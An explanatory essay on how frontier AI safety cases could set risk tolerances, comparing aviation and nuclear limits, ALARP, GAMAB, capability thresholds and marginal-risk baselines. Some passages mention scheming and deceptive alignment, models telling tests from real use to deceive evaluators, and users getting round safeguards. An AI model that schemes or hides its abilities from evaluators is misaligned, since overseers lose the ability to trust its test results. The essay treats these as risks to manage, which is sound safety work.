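# Risk tolerances and evaluation evidence in safety cases for frontier AI

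## What is a safety case, and why does it need a risk tolerance?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The system's developer usually writes one before a major decision, such as whether to open a plant or release a product. A reviewer then looks for weaknesses, and the decision-makers read the result. Regulators of nuclear power, petrochemical plants and railways commonly approve a safety case before they license a facility. Since 2024, researchers, companies and governments have tried to apply the practice to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models and systems of their time. A developer cannot finish a safety case without saying how much risk is acceptable, and no common standard sets that amount for frontier AI.

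*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the UK nuclear industry in 1965. Operators in energy, petrochemicals and transport had traditionally shown that a plant was safe by showing that it followed specific design rules. Accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s cast doubt on that approach, since a firm could follow the rules without thinking through how its own plant might fail (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024, *Safety cases for frontier AI*). A safety case instead requires the developer to convince reviewers, who presume the system is unsafe until shown otherwise. Buhl and colleagues report little empirical evidence on whether safety cases improve safety. Most practitioners think they work, while critics worry that they give false assurance, because an adequate one is very hard to write and review.

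### The parts of a safety case

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has done much of the work on safety cases for AI. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, AISI researchers Buhl, Hilton and colleagues list what a developer needs to demonstrate safety: a precise claim about what "safe" means, evidence, and an argument that links the two.

The argument is the easiest part of a safety case to leave out. A folder of test results or a checklist of good practice is not a safety case, because the reader still has to guess why they make the system safe enough. Feakins and colleagues find this gap in an early safety case template on cyberattacks, which gives evidence for the claim that a model poses no risk of novel attacks but no reasoning to connect the evidence to the claim.

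Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four components (scope, objectives, arguments and evidence) and illustrate them with a sketch for an imaginary model. The scope sets the conditions under which the case holds. In the sketch, anyone with a free online account can use the model, and an AI assistant monitors for misuse and alerts staff. The scope also allows for some improvement after release, such as a year of progress in prompting and in the software around the model. Once the model improves beyond that allowance, the developer must write a new case.

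The objective is the precise claim that the safety case must support. The sketch calls the risk unacceptable if the model has at least a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The argument breaks the objective into smaller claims that are meant to imply it together. In the sketch, these are that the model lacks a series of dangerous abilities and that a model without those abilities could not cause such an event. The evidence includes test results, a report from outside testers who tried to draw out dangerous behaviour, expert views on which levels of ability are dangerous, and a forecast of how much future improvements could add to the model's abilities. A reviewer has to check the logic as well as the evidence, because the smaller claims could all be true without implying the objective.

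An inability argument is an argument that a model is safe because it cannot do what the harm requires. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes three other kinds of argument for models too capable for an inability argument. A developer can argue that controls such as monitoring would stop a capable model from doing damage, or that the model reliably behaves as intended even though it could do damage. For very advanced systems, a developer might rely on the judgement of other AI systems that it already has reason to trust. Roughly, the later arguments in this list are for more capable models, and less is known about how to support them.

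### Why "safe" needs a level of risk

Suppose a company says its model is safe to release. Its testers have asked the model 200 times to break into a website, and the model has failed every time. Is that good evidence for the company's claim?

Nobody can tell yet, partly because the company has not said which harm it means. The 200 failures have no bearing on help with poisons, for example. Suppose it means website break-ins, and expects users to attempt 10,000 of them a year. If the sites are hobby pages and the company will tolerate 500 successes a year, the limit is one success in every 20 attempts. A model that succeeded that often would have less than a 1 in 28,000 chance of failing 200 independent tests in a row, so this result is strong evidence that the model meets the limit.

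If the sites instead belong to hospitals and the company accepts only one success a year, the limit becomes one success in 10,000 attempts. A model ten times worse than that would still fail all 200 tests about four times out of five, so this result is almost no evidence that the model meets the limit. If the company accepts only one success in ten years, the limit is ten times stricter again. The limit changes because the company accepts less harm, while the model and the test stay the same.

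Clymer and colleagues include these choices in their definition. They require a developer to estimate the probability that its AI systems will cause a catastrophe during a "deployment window", the period for which the case holds, and to show that this probability is below an acceptable threshold, such as 0.1%. They define a catastrophe as devastation of a specified severity, such as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths, and recommend lower thresholds for worse outcomes.

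If the deployment window lasts a year, that 0.1% limit is 10,000 times higher than the one in ten million in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, for harms of roughly the same size. A model with a one-in-a-million yearly chance of killing a few thousand people would be well within the first limit but ten times over the second. Both figures are only illustrations, and neither group defends its number as the right one. But whoever sets the actual limit will decide much of the safety case's outcome before any testing starts.

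### Terms for risk and its limits

Risk here means the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. A risk tolerance is the most risk that a company, regulator or society will accept, however they state it. "We will not release a model that poses severe risk" is a risk tolerance, though a vague one. A risk threshold is a tolerance stated as a likelihood and a severity, such as a one in ten million chance per year of 1,000 deaths.

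AI developers have mostly used capability thresholds instead of risk tolerances. A capability threshold is a level of model ability, such as being able to guide a novice through a serious cyberattack, at which the developer adds safeguards or stops. Capability serves as a proxy for risk because testers can observe how a model responds when they ask it for help, but they can't observe the yearly probability of a catastrophe that has never happened.

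A threshold that stands in for a risk tolerance still implies one, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out. The paper discusses a developer whose threshold for cyberattacks refers to additional expected harm at "severe scale", and objects that the developer never defines severe harm. The developer had noted that the science of AI risk assessment is still young. The paper agrees, but replies that the company will operate with some tolerance anyway and would do better to state the one it currently uses. This seems right, because a company that releases a model has accepted whatever risk comes with it, whether or not it wrote down a figure. The paper recommends stating the maximum acceptable risk in each domain, ideally as a probability and a severity, with severity measured in lives or money.

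Residual risk is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. Feakins and colleagues give the example of a nuclear plant, where some chance of a radiological spill always remains because the plant runs on radioactive material. In established practice, a named "risk owner" must either accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. The paper's AI example is scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims of its own. OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo Research reported a training method that cut scheming from over 10% to under 1%. That is a large improvement, but whether under 1% is good enough depends on what the model could do in the remaining cases and on how much of that the risk owner, the regulator and the people affected will tolerate.

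### Risk and confidence

The size of a risk and confidence in the estimate of that risk are different quantities, but they are easy to confuse because people express both as probabilities.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) uses a weather forecast to distinguish a prediction from confidence in it. A forecaster who predicts a sunny day can add, "and I am 95% confident in this forecast," if past records show that such predictions are wrong one time in 20. The 95% describes how reliable the forecaster's methods are. In a safety case, the prediction might be that a model has less than a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing a disaster. The confidence is the probability that the argument and evidence for that prediction are sound.

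Even when an argument estimates a low risk, the chance that the argument is wrong can make the overall risk much higher. Suppose a developer is 95% confident in an argument that the yearly risk is below a limit of one in ten million. Suppose also that if the argument is wrong, the true risk is one in a thousand (an invented figure). The overall risk is then at least 5% of one in a thousand, or one in 20,000. That is 500 times the limit, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is wrong.

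Barrett and colleagues describe how a developer can trade the strength of a safety claim against confidence in it. The developer may make a very strong claim, such as "this system poses no cyber risk", and accept that few people will have much confidence in it. Or it may make a weaker claim that it can defend better, for instance that the probability of harm above a stated number of dollars or lives is no more than some percentage. A decision-maker who knows only the claimed level of risk, or only the confidence in the claim, cannot compare these options. A complete risk tolerance therefore has to specify both the maximum acceptable risk and how confident the developer must be that the system stays within it.

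High confidence in a safety case is hard to achieve. Barrett and colleagues examined a small fragment of a safety case on cyber misuse, with just seven components, and found that 95% confidence in the whole fragment required about 99.3% confidence in each component (0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95). This assumes that every component must hold and that the doubts about them are independent. The researchers note that several different lines of argument for the same claim might lower the confidence required in each component. A full safety case has far more than seven components, though, and many of them concern future events.

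Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 safety practitioners, of whom 13 took a negative view of putting numbers on confidence and one took a positive view. The sceptics doubted that anyone can reliably reduce qualitative evidence to a single value. A reviewer can still ask how big the risk is and, separately, how the developer knows, without putting a number on confidence. Engineering standards for cars and aircraft software specify how much rigour a given level of risk requires. Frontier AI has no such standard, so developers must decide for themselves when they have done enough.

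### Safety cases and company frameworks

Most leading developers already have a frontier safety framework, a published policy on which dangers the company tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. The framework covers all of the company's frontier models, whereas a safety case covers one system in one setting. A developer can use a safety case to show that the system meets the company's policy.

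Buhl and colleagues argue that a safety case must justify the developer's safety policy as well as show that the developer has followed it. Suppose a policy requires extra safeguards once a model can help a novice make a known biological weapon, and a new model falls just short of that threshold. Releasing the model without those safeguards would comply with the policy, but the safety case must also explain why a model just below the threshold is safe enough to release to millions of people. That explanation requires a definition of "safe enough", which the capability threshold does not provide.

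### How the idea reached AI

Clymer and colleagues published their proposal in March 2024. In August 2024, the AI Security Institute (AISI), then called the AI Safety Institute, announced its own programme in *Safety cases at AISI*. By then, Anthropic had mentioned "affirmative cases" in its plans for more capable models, and Google DeepMind had mentioned in its plans a safety case that a team of adversarial testers would check.

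AISI considered capability tests sufficient for the models of the day, which lacked the abilities that the gravest risks require. It held that nobody could yet write a full safety case for much more advanced models. It called its work "sketches", best guesses at the arguments and evidence that a particular safety method would need, and did not expect any sketch written in 2024 to provide high confidence. By February 2025 the institute's researchers had published further work, but Buhl, Hilton and colleagues still listed as an open problem how to specify a safety case's top-level claim, which is where a risk tolerance would go.

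Some developers have since avoided the term or qualified it. Bowman (2025), in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, explains that Anthropic chose the weaker name "risk report" for its assessment of one of its models because in other fields "safety case" implies rigorous methods and decades of failure statistics. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) describes safety cases as an "aspirational north star".

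Safety engineers such as Feakins and colleagues also argue that much of the AI literature concentrates on the moment of release and treats a model as safe because the developer's tests found nothing wrong. They observe that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that test flights are one step among many. The criticism applies more to Clymer and colleagues, who focus on deployment decisions, than to Buhl, Sett and colleagues, who describe a safety case as a living document that developers begin during design and keep updating after release. Timing also matters for the choice of a risk tolerance, because engineers in older industries derive their safety requirements from obligations that regulators and standards bodies have already set, and can design towards them from the start.

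## How do aviation and nuclear power decide what risk is acceptable?

Papers on frontier AI often borrow two figures from older industries, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) quotes both. US aviation guidance allows a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing at most once in a billion flight-hours. UK nuclear guidance treats a member of the public's yearly risk of death as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Both figures appear in the regulators' own documents, but each covers something narrower than these summaries suggest, and neither regulator decides on the figure alone.

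### One in a billion flight-hours

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves aircraft designs in the United States. Its *System Design and Analysis* (2024) is the current source for the aviation figure. It replaced a 1988 circular without changing the figure.

The limit applies separately to each "catastrophic failure condition". A failure condition is a problem, such as the loss of all flight controls, that results from one or more faults in an aircraft. It is catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. An airliner can have many such conditions, so its total risk can be well above one in a billion per hour even if each condition meets the limit.

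The figure has a fairly informal origin. When British regulators certified Concorde in the 1960s, they put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight-hours. They guessed that a tenth of those accidents came from the design of aircraft systems, and concluded that accidents of this kind should happen less than once in 10 million flight-hours. Checking every hazard against a combined total turned out to be impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the total, which is one in a billion flight-hours.

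If 1,000 aircraft of one type each fly 60,000 hours before they retire, the fleet flies 60 million hours in all. A failure condition exactly at the limit has about a 6% chance of happening at least once in those hours. If 100 conditions were all exactly at the limit, the fleet would have about six catastrophic failures. The FAA says the limit is not a goal for accident rates. It keeps the limit because aircraft designed under it and its accompanying rules have proved acceptably safe in service.

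Those other rules matter as much as the numerical limit. With narrow exceptions, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. Meeting the limit is not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen. The FAA does not use probabilities where it cannot support them. It exempts emergency evacuation equipment from the calculation because too many different events can lead to an evacuation. Instead, it requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations. It also considers it infeasible to assign probabilities to mistakes by pilots and maintenance crews.

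### The two nuclear limits

The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) publishes principles that its inspectors use to judge safety cases. The 2014 edition, revised in 2020, applies the limits of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million to the yearly risk that a person outside a nuclear site dies from a radiation accident there. The limits apply to the total risk from all facilities on the site, so a site with five plants gets the same allowance as a site with one. Koessler and colleagues give the figures "per plant-year", which could suggest that each plant gets its own allowance.

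The ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a draft for consultation, sets out several pairs of limits:

| Yearly risk | Unacceptable above | Broadly acceptable below |
|---|---|---|
| Death of a worker, from all sources of risk | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| Death of a member of the public, from all sources of risk | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
| Death of any one person, from radiation accidents at a site | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
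| Accidents at a site that kill 100 or more people | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |

The last row is closest to the catastrophes that AI safety cases discuss. Buhl and colleagues' illustrative limit is one in ten million per year for an event that kills at least 1,000 people. This is the same probability as the lower nuclear limit, but it applies to deadlier events. The 0.1% that Clymer and colleagues gave as an example is 100 times the upper nuclear limit, if their deployment window lasts a year. The comparison is rough because the nuclear limits cover one site, while people may use an AI model all over the world.

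ONR expects plants to stay below the upper limit, but it may let an old plant keep running at an "unacceptable" risk if the operator shows that it has no reasonably practicable way to cut the risk in the short term. Inspectors then look for a plan to reduce the risk as soon as is reasonably practicable, and consider shutting the plant down if there is none. Below the lower limit, inspectors stop seeking improvements, provided that they find the risk estimate credible. The draft renames the lower limit the "regulatory focus level" and warns against treating it as a target.

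### As low as reasonably practicable

The limits have no legal status. The legal duty is to reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable", which regulators usually express as "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. When a risk falls between the two limits, the operator must keep adding safety measures until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes, even though the risk is already below the upper limit.

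In an invented example, a thousand people live near a plant, and each has a 1 in 100,000 yearly risk of dying in an accident there. That is 0.01 expected deaths a year, or 0.3 over the plant's remaining 30 years. A backup cooling system would halve the risk and so prevent 0.15 deaths on average. If preventing one death is worth £2 million, the system's benefit is £300,000.

The system would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test at any price above £300,000. Under ALARP, the operator would still have to buy it at £450,000, because a cost of one and a half times the benefit is not grossly disproportionate. At £30 million, or 100 times the benefit, the operator could refuse. At £2 million, the operator and the regulator might well disagree, and ONR's principles contain no ratio that would resolve the disagreement.

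Feakins and colleagues suggest that ALARP could help with a puzzle about extreme AI risks. If human extinction is infinitely severe, then a model with even a negligible chance of causing it appears to pose an infinite risk, and no release could ever be acceptable. They propose that a developer could still release the model once further reductions in risk would cost grossly more than they gained. But this works only if someone first puts a finite value on the harm. If the harm is treated as infinite, no cost is disproportionate to the benefit of reducing the risk, so the developer would have to keep spending indefinitely.

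ALARP does have one advantage for a field with poor risk estimates. Even if a developer doesn't know a model's total risk, it may be able to tell that a cheap safeguard would remove a good part of it. ALARP would require that safeguard whatever the total was.

### At least as good as before

French rail and metro systems follow a rule called GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, or "at least as good overall"), which requires a new transport system to be at least as safe as an equivalent system already in service. This avoids naming an acceptable level of risk.

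The word "overall" allows trade-offs. Suppose an existing metro line has three deaths a year, two from falls onto the track and one from collisions. A planned driverless line has platform doors that would cut deaths from falls to 0.5, but its software would raise deaths from collisions to 1.5. The new line passes because its total would be two deaths a year, down from three. If it does as well as planned, it becomes the standard for the next line, so the requirement tightens over time.

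GAMAB needs an existing system that does the same job and has a known safety record, such as an older metro line when a new one is built. A frontier model has a predecessor, but developers build the new model largely to do things the old one could not, and those new abilities are often the reason for concern. The older model may also have been in use for only a few months, and may not have been shown to be acceptably safe. AI policy also uses comparisons with a baseline, in the form of marginal risk, but GAMAB caps the new system's total risk, whereas a limit on added risk can let the total grow with each release.

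### What makes the figures usable

The Concorde calculation began with an accident rate that regulators could estimate from experience, and they have continued to correct the rules after accidents. After accidents and incidents exposed weak standards, the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) tightened the requirements for hidden faults, which nobody notices when they occur. The rule also followed recommendations that US accident investigators made as early as 1999, so correction can be very slow.

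Frontier AI has many records of small failures, but none of the catastrophes that its safety cases are meant to rule out. Nuclear engineers face a milder form of this problem. ONR accepts that they often have to analyse accidents of which there is little or no experience, and expects them to use cautious assumptions and professional judgement. But they can estimate how likely an accident is from the reliability of individual safety systems. An AI developer can measure how often a filter blocks dangerous requests in a test, but that rate may not hold once people look for ways around the filter.

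Aircraft designs also change slowly enough that past experience with them remains relevant. The FAA lets a manufacturer cite the service record of comparable equipment on other aircraft, but requires it to assess the effect of any later modification. Frontier AI developers, by contrast, replace their leading models within months, and a clean record for one model is weak evidence about a more capable successor. Even an unchanged model can gain abilities from new tools and better prompting.

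Engineers in both industries know enough about how their systems fail to draw fault trees, which start from an accident and work back through the combinations of failures that could produce it. The FAA intends its probabilities only for "statistically controllable" hazards. Frontier AI partly meets this condition. Researchers can set out the steps by which a criminal might use a model to build a weapon, but nobody can list the internal causes of a model's misbehaviour as an engineer can list the ways a hydraulic system fails.

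Much of the risk from frontier AI also comes from deliberate misuse. The nuclear limits above cover accidents, and ONR has separate principles for security. Attackers differ from equipment failures because they look for another route when a safeguard blocks them. Copying the nuclear limits would therefore leave out misuse, which is the main concern of many AI safety cases.

Finally, both industries have a regulator with the authority to set the level of acceptable risk. US law charges the FAA with setting minimum standards for aircraft design. In the UK, nobody may operate a nuclear installation without a licence from ONR, and the standard licence requires an adequate safety case. The UK's limits trace back to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. In 1986, the head of the inquiry recommended that the Health and Safety Executive publish guidelines on how much risk to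 workers and the public was tolerable. HSE (1992), which set out the executive's approach to tolerable risk, grew out of that inquiry.

No regulator has set a comparable figure for frontier AI. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set one, but warn that estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to base decisions on such a figure alone. Governments could authorize a regulator to set a limit before the science improves, but nobody could yet check a model against it with much confidence, partly because showing that a risk is below a very low limit takes so much evidence.

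### The critique from safety engineering

Some safety engineers think AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but little of the method. Feakins and colleagues point out that the leading papers justify AI safety cases by their use in nuclear power, aviation and similar industries. They argue that if AI researchers adopt none of the established techniques, success in those industries is no reason to expect success in AI.

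Feakins and colleagues criticize how AI safety cases treat hazards, the potential sources of harm that engineers identify first. AI safety cases tend to start from a catastrophe of a certain size, such as billions of dollars in damage. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model that has learned the wrong goal is a hazard only once it could cause that much damage, or only if it is also superintelligent and scheming. They also object to separate safety cases for separate stages, such as a "pretraining safety case", because decisions at one stage affect the dangers at the next.

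Their alternative is a case study of an argument that covers a model's whole life. The top-level claim is that the system does not lead to catastrophic impact. The level below covers two hazardous events. One is that the model has capabilities relevant to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The other is deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developer's aims while pursuing others. For each event, the argument covers controls during development, at deployment and afterwards, and links each control to evidence.

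In an example about weapons, a developer tries to reduce the risk from a model whose abilities come from its training data. The data is too large for the developer to remove every dangerous fact, so the developer uses human feedback to train the model to refuse harmful requests. Because that training is imperfect, the developer also teaches the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. Someone must then formally accept the remaining risk, including side effects such as a greater tendency to flatter users.

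As the example shows, the method produces a useful record of what the developer tried, in what order, and who accepted the result. But the record does not show how much risk is left after the last step, and the top-level claim does not include a tolerable amount, so a reviewer could follow the whole argument and still not know whether the model was safe enough.

One reply to the critique is that some established methods assume a bounded system. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) explains that risk management normally begins with a system's intended use, likely users and boundaries. A general-purpose model has a very wide range of uses, and its capabilities depend on the prompts, tools and other software people combine with it. Feakins and colleagues concede part of this, since they expect many quantitative methods to work poorly for frontier AI.

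In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) propose restoring the boundary by arguing about the wider system that contains the model. For example, a hospital that uses a model to suggest treatments can identify the patients, the staff and the likely errors. This is good advice for the hospital, but it helps less when a developer is deciding whether to release the same model to millions of people for any purpose.

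Even if the reply is right, AI developers can still be expected to use some of the older methods. The FAA acknowledges that modern aircraft systems are also too complex to test exhaustively. It therefore accepts a disciplined development process as part of showing that a system is safe, with more rigour where a failure would do more harm. Parts of that process will be hard to copy, because engineers check an aircraft system against a complete set of written requirements and nobody has such a set for a frontier model. But even without knowing every use of its model, a developer can assume that any single safeguard will fail and ask whether the others would still prevent a catastrophe.

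### The Nimrod safety case

Established practice can fail badly too. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared a safety case for the Nimrod only a few years earlier.

Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the independent review of the loss, reported in 2009 that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the key dangers. It had not properly assessed the hazard of fuel leaking onto a very hot air duct and igniting. BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified", yet officials signed off the work. Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years, which turned writing the safety case into a paperwork exercise.

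Habli and colleagues cite the review as a warning against writing safety cases without changing how people think about safety. The Nimrod's long record should have been useful evidence, but it made the people responsible less curious about what could go wrong. A frontier AI developer has a much shorter record and a commercial reason to want a favourable answer, so its reviewers need to look for dangers the safety case omits as well as check the ones it lists.

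## How could a risk tolerance for frontier AI be stated?

A company could state its tolerance for risk from biological weapons in at least four forms. The examples in this table are invented.

| Form | Example | What someone must measure |
|---|---|---|
| Risk threshold | The model raises the yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people by at most 1 in 10,000 | How many groups attempt attacks, how often they succeed with and without the model, and how much harm follows |
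| Capability threshold | The model cannot guide a novice through making a known pathogen | How well the model, or people using it, perform on tests |
| Limit on marginal risk | The model is at most 10% riskier than the company's last one | The risk from the new model and from the baseline |
| Qualitative grade | The risk is "very low" | Whatever the person giving the grade thinks relevant |

The forms overlap. The risk threshold in the first row limits an increase, for instance, so it also depends on a baseline.

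### Risk thresholds

A risk threshold is the most direct way to state a risk tolerance, because it limits the harm itself. In an example from Koessler and colleagues, the likelihood that cybercriminals use an AI system to cause a stated amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a stated number of percentage points. A company can use such a threshold directly by estimating a model's risk, then adding safeguards or holding the model back if the estimate exceeds the threshold. It can also use the threshold indirectly, by working out in advance which capabilities would push the risk too high and testing its models for them.

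The main argument for risk thresholds is that they are more principled than capability thresholds. A company has to state which harms it wants to prevent, and how much of each it would accept, before it knows how its next model will perform. It can also compare very different dangers. If a month of engineering work could prevent ten expected deaths from cyberattacks or 200 from engineered pathogens, measuring both in expected deaths shows where to spend the month. And a risk estimate can include circumstances that capability tests don't measure. For example, a model becomes more dangerous when more groups are trying to build a weapon, even though its test scores stay the same.

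The main argument against numerical tolerances is that nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Raman, Madkour and colleagues warn that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes rest on debatable assumptions and may produce a very broad range. They cite a study in which the consultancy Gryphon Scientific estimated that accidental releases from laboratories could cause a global pandemic once every 560 to 13,000 years. Critics heavily contested even that range. A tolerance of one pandemic in 2,000 years would fall within it, so the estimate could not show whether laboratories met the limit.

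Such estimates are also easy to manipulate. An analyst who wants a model to pass can leave out a route to harm, halve the assumed number of attackers or count only the first year's deaths, without falsifying any test results. Koessler and colleagues would partly address this by making a company's threshold stricter the fewer scenarios and types of harm it analyses, because those it leaves out also carry risk. They would also make the threshold stricter when it covers a shorter period.

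Tolerances for some harms are very hard to state in this form. Deaths and financial losses can be counted, but Ziosi and colleagues report that researchers still struggle to express damage to fundamental rights in the terms of risk management.

Koessler and colleagues conclude that companies should define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. They would give risk thresholds a more direct role if risk estimates became more reliable.

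### Deriving a capability threshold

A hypothetical derivation can start from the table's risk threshold, under which the company accepts at most an extra 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an attack that kills 1,000 people.

The derivation begins with a scenario in which the harm could happen. In this example, a small group without specialist training uses the model to make and release a known pathogen. A full derivation would cover more scenarios, but a complete list is extremely hard to draw up, and Koessler and colleagues advise starting with a limited number.

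The company then estimates how often groups try. Suppose there is one serious attempt every ten years, or 0.1 a year. To stay within 0.0001 extra attacks a year, the model may raise an attempt's chance of success by no more than 0.001 (0.0001 divided by 0.1), or 0.1 percentage points.

If the company expects its safeguards (filters and account bans) to stop nine out of ten groups, the model could help each group that gets through ten times as much without exceeding the limit. The permitted rise for each of those groups is then one percentage point.

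Finally, the company turns that figure into something it can test. Experts might judge that a novice group gains one percentage point once the model can reliably talk it through three of five difficult laboratory steps. The company sets its capability threshold at two steps to leave a safety margin. Testers can then count the steps before each release without having to estimate the number of terrorists again.

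The resulting threshold depends on every guess used to derive it. If groups make one serious attempt a year instead of one a decade, a model that just meets the threshold could carry ten times the intended risk. The risk could also be higher than intended if attackers learn to get round the filters. The company therefore has to repeat the derivation when its assumptions change. Still, deriving a capability threshold has an advantage over simply picking one, because a reviewer can see which assumption to dispute.

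A company can also game a capability threshold. If testers make little effort to draw out a model's abilities, the model will seem less capable than it is. Or the company can define the dangerous capability so narrowly that a model falls short of it on a minor detail, such as needing help with one easy step.

Later work has filled in parts of this scheme. In *Risk Tiers*, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) propose several levels of expected harm instead of a single limit, with the company's response to each fixed in advance. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how to estimate the risk without AI from historical frequencies, incident reports and case studies, with at least one full expert review of each scenario. There is still no agreement on the numbers. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) considered it unclear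 which specific thresholds would be appropriate.

### The Berkeley numbers

Raman and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, did put figures on some thresholds. Their most detailed proposal concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They would treat a model as an intolerable risk if it does any of the following at any relevant stage of an attack:

- It raises the attacker's estimated chance of success by at least 25 percentage points.
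- It raises the accuracy, completeness or another key quality of an attack plan by at least 25 points on a 100-point scale.
- It brings non-experts at least halfway to expert performance, provided that the gain is at least 10 points.

For example, if novices score 20 in a test and experts score 60, a model that lifts novices to 40 meets the last condition.

The researchers aim to set the limit at a "substantial" increase in danger, which is larger than the smallest increase a good experiment could detect but smaller than turning a novice into an expert. They don't want to discourage honest measurement, because if every detectable increase were intolerable, a developer would have a reason to run tests too weak to detect one.

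The gap below expert level serves as a safety margin, which the researchers consider especially important for open-weight models. Anyone can download the internal parameters, or weights, of these models and retrain them to remove safeguards, and the developer cannot withdraw the models. They also want some thresholds set as if there were no safeguards, because users can easily get round safeguards. In the invented derivation, that would cut the permitted rise from one percentage point back to 0.1.

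Raman and colleagues describe their thresholds as conservative, but whether 25 points is conservative depends on how many people attempt attacks. Suppose again that there is one serious attempt a decade. A model that raised the overall chance of success by 24 points would pass but add about one successful attack every 42 years, which is 240 times the invented limit of 1 in 10,000 a year. The real effect could be much smaller, because testers usually rate plans on paper and a gain at one stage may not carry through to the whole attack. The researchers accept that their thresholds should ideally come with an explicit risk tolerance and estimates of likelihood.

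They would also call a model intolerable if it can substantially and persistently deceive its evaluators about its abilities or safety. Nobody can yet detect that reliably, so they suggest a preliminary stand-in that treats a model as too risky if it can tell a test from real use at least 60% of the time, unless there is strong evidence that it is aligned. The researchers point out that a deceptive model could recognise the test and deliberately answer at random, which would score 50%. The 60% threshold may also have become hard to apply. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so strict enforcement might stop many current models.

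Most of the other proposals are descriptions without numbers. One describes a model with enough expertise to help create novel or highly sophisticated cyberattacks. Another describes systems that could displace so many jobs that, without measures such as a basic income, large groups of people would have no means to live. A developer can at least partly test for the first but not the second, because the second depends on what governments do.

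### Marginal risk and its baselines

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to a chosen baseline, so whether the model passes can depend on which baseline is chosen. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a novice group has a 10% chance of carrying out an attack with a company's new model.

| Baseline | Chance of success at baseline | Change with the new model |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2% | Up 8 points |
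| The company's last model | 9% | Up 1 point |
| A rival's model | 11% | Down 1 point |

If the company allows a rise of two points, its model fails against the first baseline and passes against the other two.

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates baselines without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, from those that include the most dangerous models already available. It finds that developers' policies are inconsistent about which they use. The baseline can also determine which dangers a policy covers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, considers safety frameworks especially valuable where a model offers more than existing tools do.

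Some dangers have no baseline without AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* makes an exception for scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system, since these cannot happen without one.

Comparisons with rivals are the easiest to abuse. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, explain that a company can overestimate a rival's model, perhaps by relying on the rival's publicity, or underestimate safeguards that the rival keeps confidential. Either mistake makes the company's own model look less risky, and competitive pressure encourages both. The researchers find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it relax safety measures because a competitor has caused more deaths.

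A rule that counts only unique danger has a similar flaw. Meta's 2025 framework, as Williams and colleagues report, applied its highest risk level only if a catastrophe would not occur without "this particular model". Under such a rule, if two companies release equally dangerous models, both could pass because neither is unique. The researchers compare this to the case of a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's operator can argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold all five operators liable.

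### How small increases add up

Suppose a company may release any model that is at most 10% riskier than the last one. If ten releases in a row use the full allowance, every model passes, but the risk grows to about 2.6 times its original level (1.1^10). After 20 such releases, it is about 6.7 times the original level.

An honest company might exceed the allowance without noticing. If one model completes 50 of 100 dangerous tasks and its successor completes 55, the difference could easily be chance. A fixed baseline limits how far risk can drift across releases. If every model had to stay within 10% of the original risk, a second 10% increase would exceed the limit, because the combined increase would be 21%.

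The same drift can happen across an industry. Williams and colleagues describe a "boiling frog" effect, in which each company considers its own increase in risk small and nobody notices the total growing. A faster version is a race to the bottom, in which one company drops its safeguards and the others follow to stay competitive. Raman and colleagues warn that using existing models as the baseline could lead to exponential growth in risk. They reject comparing a developer's new open-weight model with its previous one, because each release would permanently raise the baseline for the next.

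### The case for marginal risk

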